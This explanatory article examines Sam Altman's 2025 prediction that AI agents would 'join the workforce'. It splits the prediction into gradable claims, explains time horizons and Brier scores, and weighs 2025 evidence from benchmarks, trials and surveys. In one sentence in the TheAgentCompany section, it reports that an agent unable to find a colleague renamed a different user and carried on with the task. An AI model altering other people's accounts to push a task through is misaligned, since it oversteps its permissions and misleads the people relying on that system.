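# Predictions of when AI agents will join the workforce, and how such forecasts have turned out

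## What a dated prediction about AI agents claims

In *Reflections*, a blog post from early January, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Whether such predictions come true matters to firms deciding whether to hire and governments planning retraining. Even after the year ends, the prediction can be hard to judge, because it can be true of what a system does in a test but false of what happens in offices.

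### Agents and chatbots

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, with little human direction between steps. It is usually built around a large language model, the type of program that produces the text in ChatGPT. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a book-length technical guide, describes how an agent works as a loop. The agent takes in information about its surroundings, works out what to do, acts and observes the result, then repeats these steps until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget.

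Suppose an employee has to attend a two-day meeting in Lisbon and claim the costs afterwards. A chatbot can suggest flights, draft the request to the manager and explain the expenses policy, but the employee still makes the booking and fills in the expense form. An agent with access to the calendar, a travel site, the company card and the expenses system checks the dates and books a flight under the price limit. If the hotel next to the venue is full, it books another. After the trip, it matches the receipts to the card payments and files the claim. The two systems differ most when the hotel is full, because the agent chooses its next action based on the result of its last one, even though nobody wrote an instruction for that case.

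What counts as an agent is less clear than the example suggests. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that definitions differ from field to field and set four tests instead of adding another definition. A product had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, pursue a high-level goal, act on the world through tools and cope with loosely specified instructions across related tasks. In practice this meant at least three tool calls without human help, plus permission to change things on a computer. Three tool calls is a low bar for a product meant to join a workforce. A month after his prediction, Altman described a future software-engineering agent as a junior virtual co-worker that would need lots of human supervision. Someone waiting for that co-worker could grade the same prediction differently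 from someone who counts every product in the index as an agent.

### The parts of a deadline forecast

A deadline forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated date. To be fully checkable it needs two more things: a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true. Here is a complete one, invented for illustration:

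- Event: at least 10% of American companies with more than 250 employees use an AI agent to process most of their supplier invoices.
- Date: 31 December 2027.
- Probability: 30%.
- Resolution criterion: the answer to a named question in a named government survey, in the first edition that covers the date. Pilot projects do not count.

Without the date, the forecast can never be proved wrong. Without the probability, a reader has only a word like "may", which could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Without the criterion, people start arguing about what would have counted only after they know what happened, when each side already has a preferred answer.

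Small changes in how the predicted event is defined can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which many readers would take for nearly the same event. Forecasting platforms also have to replace a broad idea with a narrower event they can check. The narrower event is usually easier to achieve, so Sarma and colleagues suspect that the platforms' dates are too early for the broad idea.

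### Capability, deployment and impact

Predictions about AI at work come in three kinds. A capability claim is about what a system can do in a test, a deployment claim is about how widely people use it in real work, and an impact claim is about how that use changes output, profit or employment. Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. (Language models drafted most of their report and the researchers checked it, which matters less for definitions than for findings.) They point out that a computer scientist may be right to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) by 2030, and an economist may also be right to expect no major effect on labour until 2045.

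In 2026, a developer might demonstrate an agent that reads an invoice, matches it to the purchase order, enters it in the accounts and queues the payment. If the agent handles 95 of 100 test invoices correctly, the claim "AI agents can process invoices" is then true, at least for similar invoices and at that error rate. The claim stays true even if no company ever buys the product.

Before a company can use the agent, someone has to connect it to the accounting software, satisfy the auditors and decide who is responsible for a payment to the wrong supplier. The contract for the current system may also have two years left. If a fifth of large companies are using the agent by 2029, a modest deployment claim comes true three years after the capability claim.

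Costs may hardly have changed by then. If a clerk used to spend six minutes on each invoice, and now spends four minutes checking the agent's work plus another 20 minutes fixing each of the 5% that go wrong, the average is 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 minutes. The company saves one minute in six, but this improves its results only if the clerks use the time for other valuable work or the company employs fewer of them. An impact claim such as "agents have sharply cut the cost of accounts departments" might not be true until 2031, when the error rate has fallen far enough for clerks to check a sample instead of every invoice.

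The years are made up, and events usually follow this sequence but not always. Firms sometimes buy software that doesn't work, and one early adopter can profit long before the rest of its industry follows. The gap also has no standard length. Sarma and colleagues cite a lag of two to four decades before electric power raised productivity across American manufacturing, but caution that software delivered over the internet can spread much faster.

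### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Most of the evidence for capability claims comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them with one another and over time. On MMLU, a well-known exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, against roughly 90% for human experts. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test did little to distinguish them. GPT-4 could also correctly guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which raised concern that the test's questions had leaked into the training data.

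Even a clean score of 86% is hard for an employer to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI-testing organisation METR, proposed a measure based on working time, which managers already use. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

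METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the time a human needs, the curve has the form

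P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. At *t* = *H* the fraction *t*/*H* is 1 and the probability is one half. For 80% success, (*t*/*H*)^β has to equal 1/4. So if β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a half-hour horizon at 80%.

Whether an agent with a 50% success rate is useful to an employer depends mostly on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a firm gives such an agent a task that takes a person two hours. If a colleague can reliably tell good work from bad in 20 minutes and redoes the failures from scratch, the human time averages 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 80 minutes instead of 120. If checking takes 70 minutes, because the checker has to retrace most of the work, the average rises to 130 minutes and the firm would do better without the agent.

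METR (2026), in a note by one of the original paper's main authors, warns that a model's horizon does not mean an employer can delegate every shorter task to it. Where errors are serious and hard to spot, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile. With β = 1, the formula would put the 98% horizon of the two-hour model at about two and a half minutes, but that number is unreliable. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, far more than it has.

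Failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks the agent does reliably can delegate them with much less checking.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person; when agents succeed, they are usually several times faster. The person in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the firm's systems. The tasks are self-contained and a program can grade most of them, which is not true of most jobs. They are also mainly software tasks. When METR applied its method to work that involves looking at a screen and operating it, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to the note. Booking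 a trip through ordinary websites involves a lot of this kind of work. The estimates are imprecise even for software tasks. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other values. Much of the method for checking this comes from weather forecasting, where outcomes are known within hours. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or higher. The forecasts did separate wet periods from dry ones, but the high probabilities were much too high.

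Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, also proposed the score that now carries his name. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's own version added the squared gap for "no rain" to the one for "rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

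The score squares the error so that a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. If the true chance of an event is *q* and she states *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Rounding 80% up to certainty for effect therefore makes her expected score worse.

A good score requires more than calibration. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Someone who had answered 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored a worse 0.42, and the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* uses the word "skill" for accuracy relative to an unskilled forecast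 of this type.

A single forecast can have a Brier score, but it cannot show whether the forecaster is calibrated. If she gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may still be calibrated, because such events should fail to happen three times in ten. A single outcome can refute only a stated probability of 0% or 100%. Even ten forecasts at 70% are weak evidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see five or fewer come true about one time in seven. With a hundred such forecasts, she should expect about 70 to come true, give or take five or so, and bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation for a result of 50.

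That arithmetic holds only if the outcomes are independent, and the outcomes of AI predictions often aren't. Ten forecasts that all depend on whether agents become reliable enough to work without a checker may all come true or all fail, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent forecasts would.

### The order of judging

To judge a prediction such as Altman's, a judge first splits its wording into claims about capability, deployment and impact. The judge then writes a resolution criterion for each claim, ideally without considering what happened, and grades the claim on events before the deadline. A claim that failed by its deadline may have come true some months later, so the judge then measures the delay.

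One grade and one delay are weak evidence about the forecaster, and weaker evidence about forecasts of this type in general. The next step is to compare the prediction with other dated predictions by leaders of AI companies, the time earlier technologies took, decades of expert opinion on AI, and the records of forecasters who have let others score their probabilities. The judge can then look for the stage between a test score and paid work at which delays tend to occur, and estimate the probability that the next deadline will be met.

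## Turning "join the workforce" into claims that can be graded

Altman posted "Reflections" on 5 January 2025. Most of the post is about the launch of ChatGPT and his firing by OpenAI's board in 2023. The prediction is one sentence near the end. Altman starts it with "We believe" and predicts that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that these agents may "materially change the output of companies". Nothing else in the post is about agents, so a judge has only that sentence to work from.

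### The wording

Altman's "We believe" is weaker than the language around it. One sentence earlier, he writes that OpenAI is "now confident" it knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a little later he is "pretty confident" that everyone will soon see what OpenAI sees. He probably chose "believe" and "may" on purpose, since the confidence he expresses varies this much within a few lines.

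"In 2025" is the clearest part. The deadline is 31 December 2025.

The word "first" makes the prediction easier to meet, because a handful of agents would be enough. It is also slightly puzzling, since companies were already selling agents of a kind. Two days later, NDTV's news report *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) mentioned tools from Microsoft and Anthropic that could move a mouse and type. Altman must have thought that the agents of 2024 did not yet count as workers, but he doesn't explain what would make the next ones count.

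Altman put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, which marks it as a metaphor. Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, takes it to mean that a manager could assign projects to an agent much as to an employee. A looser reader could say agents have joined any office where someone uses one for any task.

"Materially" suggests a change big enough to matter to someone running or investing in the company. "Output" is what the company produces, not its profit or headcount. A warehouse firm that replaces 50 of its 500 staff with agents and ships the same number of orders has changed its costs but not its output.

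"Companies" is ambiguous, since Altman could have meant a few companies or companies in general. "Dogs are barking outside" is true if there are two dogs, while "dogs have four legs" is about dogs in general. A word such as "many" might not have helped. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark reports that 40% of the American intelligence analysts he surveyed refused to put any number on "many". The most common answer among the rest was "10 to 1000".

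The "and" in Altman's prediction also matters, because the chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. If he saw a 40% chance that agents would join the workforce and change output, he must have seen at least a 40% chance that they would join the workforce.

### Three readings

These ambiguities allow at least three readings, and each needs its own resolution criterion.

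| Reading | Type of claim | It comes true if, by 31 December 2025: |
|---|---|---|
| A: some firms assign real work to agents | Deployment | At least five companies that don't sell AI agents have each given an agent a recurring task of many steps that they would otherwise pay a person to do. The agent finishes most cases without a person taking over. Pilot projects do not count. |
| B: agents measurably change output at some firms | Impact | Agents have changed the output of at least three such companies by 5% or more, according to a comparison by someone other than the agent's seller. |
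| C: agents do so across many firms and occupations | Impact | In a representative national survey, at least 10% of companies report that agents changed their output by 5% or more, and the agents' work covers at least five of the 23 major occupation groups in American official statistics. |

Reading A leaves out companies that sell agents because they have a reason to use and talk about their own product. The task has to recur, since almost any system can do something impressive once.

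Reading B needs a comparison because a company whose sales rose 8% in the year it bought agents might have grown 8% anyway. A good study would compare branches that got the agents in March with similar branches that had to wait until the following year. The study can come out in 2026, as long as the output it measures dates from 2025. The criterion also applies to the whole company, so helping a shoe manufacturer's support desk close 20% more complaints would not be enough, because the company would still make the same number of shoes.

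Reading C has to be graded on managers' own estimates because nobody can run an experiment on a whole economy. These estimates are less reliable than an experimental comparison. If no survey includes this exact question, the judge has to use the closest one and acknowledge the mismatch.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and another judge could defend different ones. Anyone who sets them after 2025 also knows roughly how the year went, so round numbers are safer because they leave less room to fit the thresholds to the outcome. Each reading is harder to satisfy than the one before, so A should be at least as probable as B, and B at least as probable as C.

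Reading B is the closest to what Altman wrote. Reading A leaves out the second half of his sentence. Reading C doesn't fit well with the word "first", because the first agents to change a company's output would be unlikely to do so at a tenth of all companies within the same year.

Altman's next post on the subject also counts against reading C. In "Three Observations", from 9 February 2025, he wrote that the agents OpenAI was starting to release would "eventually" feel like virtual co-workers. He expected people in 2025 to spend their time mostly as they had in 2024. This is only weak evidence about what he meant in January, because he may have become more cautious in the five weeks between the posts, and because a company's output can change a lot while most people's days stay the same.

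By June 2025 Altman was treating part of the prediction as fulfilled. He wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that agents that can do "real cognitive work" had arrived that year, and gave computer code as his only example. This is a claim about capability, and it could be completely true without settling any of the three readings.

### How the prediction changed in the retelling

Many people first saw the prediction in a news report, often without the "may". NDTV's article opened by saying that AI agents "will" join the workforce "by 2025". Altman had written that they "may" do so "in 2025", so the prediction could still come true as late as the end of December. The article quotes his sentence correctly one paragraph later.

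Other outlets did much the same. The Express Tribune's *Sam Altman predicts virtual employees will transform workforces this year* (2025) uses "will" in the headline but "could" and "potentially" in the first sentence. At Analytics India Magazine, an AI-drafted list of key points uses "will" above a quotation that contains "may". Some headlines kept the hedge, such as Abdullahi's (2025) *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Predicts AI Agents Could Join The Workforce*, although that article's first sentence describes virtual employees as "almost ready".

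TechRadar strayed furthest from Altman's post. Its headline, *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025), reports a prediction he did not make. Altman claims in one sentence that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and in the next he discusses agents in 2025. TechRadar's writer applied that date to AGI, and also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although Altman describes superintelligence as the step beyond AGI. VentureBeat (2025) noticed that the post gives no date for AGI, and cited a Bloomberg interview in which Altman said it would "probably" arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029. But even VentureBeat wrote in its subheading that agents "will" join the workforce.

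Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, also added to the confusion when he spoke to journalists at Davos on 21 January. According to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), he thought 2025 would be the year when ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". He gave the examples of filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and added, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) reported that he repeated the claim at a Las Vegas conference in March, without the qualifier "I think".

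Weil was much more certain than Altman, but he was predicting something much easier. An agent can reserve a table without changing any company's output, and the words "be able to" make Weil's Davos remark a claim about capability. Newport presents Weil's remarks as an elaboration of Altman's "bold prediction", so readers could combine Weil's certainty with Altman's ambition into a forecast that neither man made.

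### "May" as a number

Intelligence agencies have struggled with words like "may" for decades. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had understood something far lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

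The problem has persisted. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites Andrew and Michael Mauboussin's survey of 1,700 people, in which most people's probabilities for a "real possibility" also ranged from about 20% to 80%.

Kent's remedy was a chart that assigned odds to a few phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93% and "probable" about 75%. He treated "we believe" as a synonym for "probable". He gave "may" no odds because he treated it as a synonym for "possible", which he reserved for important events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose chances nobody can estimate.

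Altman's sentence combines "we believe" with "may". Kent considered it ridiculous to take such combinations literally, because "we believe it likely" would then mean multiplying 75% by 75% to get 56%. He would have ignored "we believe" and taken the odds from the other word. Under his rules, "may" carries no odds, so Altman's sentence contains no probability.

Most readers have never seen Kent's chart, and they do attach numbers to "may". In the 1960s Wark sent a questionnaire to intelligence analysts and policy officers, and 240 analysts and 63 officers replied. The analysts' most common answer for "may" was 50%, and 73% of them were within ten points of it, just above the 70% that Wark required for a consensus. For "will" the most common answer was 100%, and 91% of analysts were close to it. One of his test sentences used the structure "we believe there is a possibility", which is similar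 to Altman's. The most common answer for that sentence was also 50%, but no more than half of either group came within ten points of it.

The agreement on "may" is weaker than it looks. When someone marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so an answer that a word could mean anything from 10% to 90% was counted as 50%. Some of the people counted at 50% probably meant "about even", while others probably meant "no idea".

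A much larger dataset puts the number lower. Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, asked visitors to an online quiz to give a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of 5,174 people:

| Phrase | Median | Range of the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Will happen | 100% | 91–100% |

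The participants were volunteers, mostly British or American and highly educated, so they resemble readers of technology news more than the general public. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives a pooled estimate of 49.5% for "may" from older studies, based on little data. A fair central value is therefore between 40% and 50%, with a wide spread. An editor raised the probability a typical reader would infer from about 40% to 100% by replacing "may" with "will".

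Readers' own expectations may also affect how they interpret a forecast. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how people and language models express doubt, describes a 1980s experiment in which participants took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a more common event. If the same is true of predictions about technology, someone who already expected agents to arrive soon would have read Altman's sentence as a more confident prediction than a sceptic would.

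Speakers and listeners can also disagree about whether a statement describes the best case or the expected one. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, gave people data on laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People wrote that the batteries *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, which few of them did. Yet in a further experiment, people took "can" statements to describe probable outcomes. These experiments tested "can", so they are only suggestive here, but if "may" works similarly, Altman could have been describing the best outcome he thought realistic for 2025 while his readers thought he was describing the one he expected.

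### What the choice of number does to the score

The Brier score shows how much depends on this. Suppose a judge decides that the claim, under whichever reading she has chosen, turned out false:

- If "may" meant 30%, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.
- If it meant 60%, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.
- If it meant 90%, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

The worst of these scores is nine times the best, even though the sentence and the events are the same. A constant 50% forecast would score 0.25. Altman does better than that if he meant 30% and worse if he meant 60%. Hardly anyone would read "may" as 90%, but a reader who knew the prediction only from NDTV's opening line would put it at least that high. "Will" is usually taken to mean 100%, which would score 1, the worst possible.

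A forecaster who gives a low probability gets a higher, and therefore worse, score if the claim comes true. At 30% the score would be (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and at 90% it would be 0.01. A forecaster can't get a good score under both outcomes by hedging, as long as someone records the probability before the result is known.

### Whether to grade it at all

Altman never gave a number, and it is reasonable to ask whether a judge should supply one for him. The main argument for grading hedged statements is accountability. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* argues that words such as "may" and "could" let pundits take credit when an event happens and escape blame when it doesn't. Kent likewise thought that analysts in his own profession were drawn to expressions that sound meaningful but free the writer from responsibility. If judges exempt every hedged statement, any executive can avoid a bad record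 by adding a word like "may".

As the head of a company that was building agents, Altman also knew about products and test results that outsiders hadn't seen. He named both a year and an event, which many predictions about technology don't do, and newspapers around the world reported what he said.

One argument against grading Altman's statement is that he said "may" without giving a probability, so any score would reflect the judge's guess about that word as much as Altman's view of 2025. Kent also saw an honest use for a word without odds, which is to alert people to something important that they should plan for. Such a warning can be worth giving even if the event never happens.

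A second objection is that the Brier score encourages honesty only in forecasters who care about their score, and the head of a company that sells agents has customers and investors to think about. A judge could end up grading an advertisement as if it were a forecast. UNLEASH (2025), a publication for personnel managers, suggested that the sentence could be part of an effort to establish OpenAI's tools at work, or "simply the idle musings of a CEO".

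The sentence was also partly a plan. NDTV cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would release an agent called Operator that same month. Altman had a good deal of control over whether OpenAI's agents went on sale in 2025, so he deserves less credit for forecasting that part. He had very little control over whether the agents changed what other companies produced.

These objections are strong reasons not to judge Altman as a forecaster by one sentence, but much weaker reasons not to grade the claim itself. Whether agents changed the output of at least three companies in 2025 doesn't depend on his motives or on what he meant by "may", and employers who read the prediction need to know the answer. So a judge can mark each reading true or false and report the score as a range. Using the 20% to 60% that most people in Kucharski's quiz gave for "may happen", a false claim scores from 0.04 to 0.36,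 and a true one from 0.64 down to 0.16.

With enough statements, a judge could estimate what probability to attach to Altman's "may". If he had made 30 dated predictions with that word and nine had come true, his "may" would have corresponded to about a 30% chance, whatever he meant by it.

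## Grading the prediction on what agents did in 2025

Some of the best evidence on what agents did in 2025 came out only in 2026.

### The agents that went on sale

In January 2025, less than three weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that fills in forms and places orders through a web browser. In February, Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits a programmer's files, runs the program and tries to fix any errors. OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex, in the spring, and ChatGPT agent, a more general successor to Operator, in July.

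Newport mistakenly places Claude Code and Codex in "previous years". The name Codex may explain part of the mistake, because OpenAI had also used it for a 2021 model that completed lines of code but was not an agent. The dates matter because coding agents are the best evidence in Altman's favour, and they could hardly be the "first" agents to join the workforce in 2025 if they had already been at work in 2024. According to METR (2026), the use of coding agents among open-source developers (who work on software whose code anyone can read and reuse) grew throughout 2025.

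A commercially available agent may still do its job badly. Newport describes ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. That is one anecdote, but two groups of researchers tested agents on office work more systematically.

### Two tests of office work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents mostly on work that freelancers had already sold to clients. They recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, bought samples of their past work, added some from elsewhere and kept 240 projects after checking them. The projects include architectural drawings, animated videos, product designs and small video games. Each comes with the client's brief, the files needed and the version a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

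Each agent received the brief and the files and produced its own version. Three people compared it with the professional's version, and the agent passed if a majority agreed that its work met the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. ChatGPT agent passed on 1.3%, and the lowest scorer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 0.8%. Out of 240 projects, that is about six, three and two successes, too few to rank the agents reliably. The projects Manus passed were worth $1,720, out of almost $144,000 for the whole set.

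Most of the failures were obvious. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' deliveries to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and 18% contained corrupt or unusable files. For example, one video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound effects for a retro game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

The index is a harsh test of whether agents could "join the workforce". A new employee can ask what the client meant and correct a draft, but the index leaves out projects that require contact with a client or a team. It also leaves out back-end programming (work on the parts of a website or app that users don't see), because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. Agents were better at programming than at most other work in 2025, so this exclusion probably lowered their scores. The index is a fairer test of whether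 agents could replace a freelancer on a whole project, which they almost never could in late 2025.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on shorter tasks in a simulated software company. The company has its own code repository, shared files, project tracker and chat system, and a language model plays the agent's colleagues in the chat. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, finance, personnel and administration. An agent earns points at checkpoints, such as downloading the right code or asking the right colleague a question, and completes the task only if it passes every checkpoint.

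In results the team added in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks, at an average cost of about $4 per task. It scored 39.3% on a second measure, which averages the completion rate and the share of points earned, so it must have earned about 48% of the points. Because completed tasks earn all their points, the agent earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, which means most of those failures were not near misses.

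Agents did better at programming than at administration or finance, although most people would find the programming harder. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers of AI models have concentrated on programming, which has well-known benchmarks and plenty of public examples, while companies keep their administrative records private. Agents also made some mistakes that a human colleague would rarely make. One could not close a welcome message that covered the page it needed. Another couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it renamed a different user and continued with the task.

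The team did not measure how well people do on the same tasks, so nobody knows how far 30% falls short of a human score. They kept the tasks fairly simple so that a program could grade most of them, and they caution against drawing conclusions about whole jobs.

The gap between 2.5% and 30% is mostly due to the choice of tasks. The freelance projects are long and often visual, and a client has to like the result, whereas the tasks at the imaginary company have clear instructions and a defined end. An employer has even more freedom to choose tasks, and needs to find only one that an agent does reliably. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that agents could not do whole jobs in 2025, but much weaker evidence that no firm could give them useful work.

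### A trial with experienced programmers

Many programmers in 2025 used AI tools as assistants and kept control of the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial for METR, measured how this affected the time tasks took. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

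Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. The 19% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers' own estimates were off by more than the width of the interval. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had taken 80 minutes but had taken 119. Economists and machine-learning experts forecast time savings of nearly 40%.

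Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the tools lacked background knowledge that nobody had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

These results cover sixteen experts working on code they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues think AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) later said the trial was much stronger evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows developers down.

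METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. The first runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and the second from 15% less to 9% more.

The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting any task that he could finish in two hours with AI but would need 20 hours to do alone. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes it look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.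 METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Programmers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, so a manager's estimate of what agents did for a whole department is weak evidence unless someone has measured the effect.

### Reading A: some firms assign real work to agents

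Reading A requires only five companies, none of which sells agents, that have handed a recurring task to an agent.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports that 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling an agent system, meaning it was expanding the system's use within at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Another 39% had begun experimenting, according to a passage of the report that Revenue Hub reprinted, and no more than 10% were scaling agents in any given function. Technology companies were ahead, with 24% scaling agents in software engineering, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*.

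About 460 of the 1,993 people McKinsey surveyed in June and July 2025 reported scaling an agent. Many of these answers may not meet the criterion, since some come from companies that sell agents and others may describe a renamed chatbot. But even if only one in fifty does, about nine companies qualify, and more could have qualified in the five months left in the year.

Surveys with stricter questions found fewer agents at work. Kell (2025), in *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?*, cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 30% of organisations were exploring agents and only 11%, still far more than five companies, were using them in production.

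Kell also describes several deployments. The bank Capital One built an agent for car dealers called Chat Concierge, which answers buyers' questions about vehicles and books appointments and test drives. A dealer would otherwise have to pay someone to do this daily work. The food company PepsiCo used agents to help test software, and its head of strategy said that they found technical gaps that people working alone would have missed. The property firm JLL had 34 agents in "discovery and development", which would not count because the criterion excludes pilot projects. Salesforce had closed 18,000 deals for its agent platform since October 2024, with clients including Reddit, Pfizer and OpenTable. Salesforce can't count because it sells agents. Its clients can, but a signed deal doesn't prove that an agent is doing useful work.

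The evidence is weakest for the requirement that agents finish most cases without a person taking over. None of the companies Kell describes gave a figure for this. City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* describes agents that created work because people had to override and audit them and clean up after their mistakes. It also cites the research firm Gartner, which found that nearly half of marketing technology leaders thought the tools failed to perform as promised.

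Those problems would rule out many deployments, but it's hard to believe they would leave fewer than five companies in the world. Reading A is about 90% likely to be true. Most of the remaining doubt is about how often people had to step in.

### Reading B: agents measurably change output at some firms

Capital One's agent, Chat Concierge, is also a promising candidate for reading B. The head of the bank's AI work told Kell that it was 55% more successful at turning enquiries into sales. With that increase, a dealer that had sold cars to 10 of every 100 people who enquired would now sell to 15 or 16.

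The 5% threshold would then be easy to reach. If the agent handles enquiries that produce a share *s* of a dealer's sales, and sales from those enquiries rise by 55%, total sales rise by 0.55 × *s*, assuming the dealer's other sales don't fall. This exceeds 5% when *s* is above about 9%, or one sale in eleven.

But the 55% figure comes from Capital One, which built the agent and supplies it to dealers, and Kell doesn't say what the company compared it with. Dealers who adopted the agent early may have already been better at selling cars, or people who chat with an agent may already be more interested in buying. Reading B requires a comparison by someone other than the seller to rule out claims like this one.

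Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which sells agents, made a bigger claim. City AM quotes him as saying that he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. Even if agents did all of that work, the cut changed the company's costs and doesn't show that it produced more.

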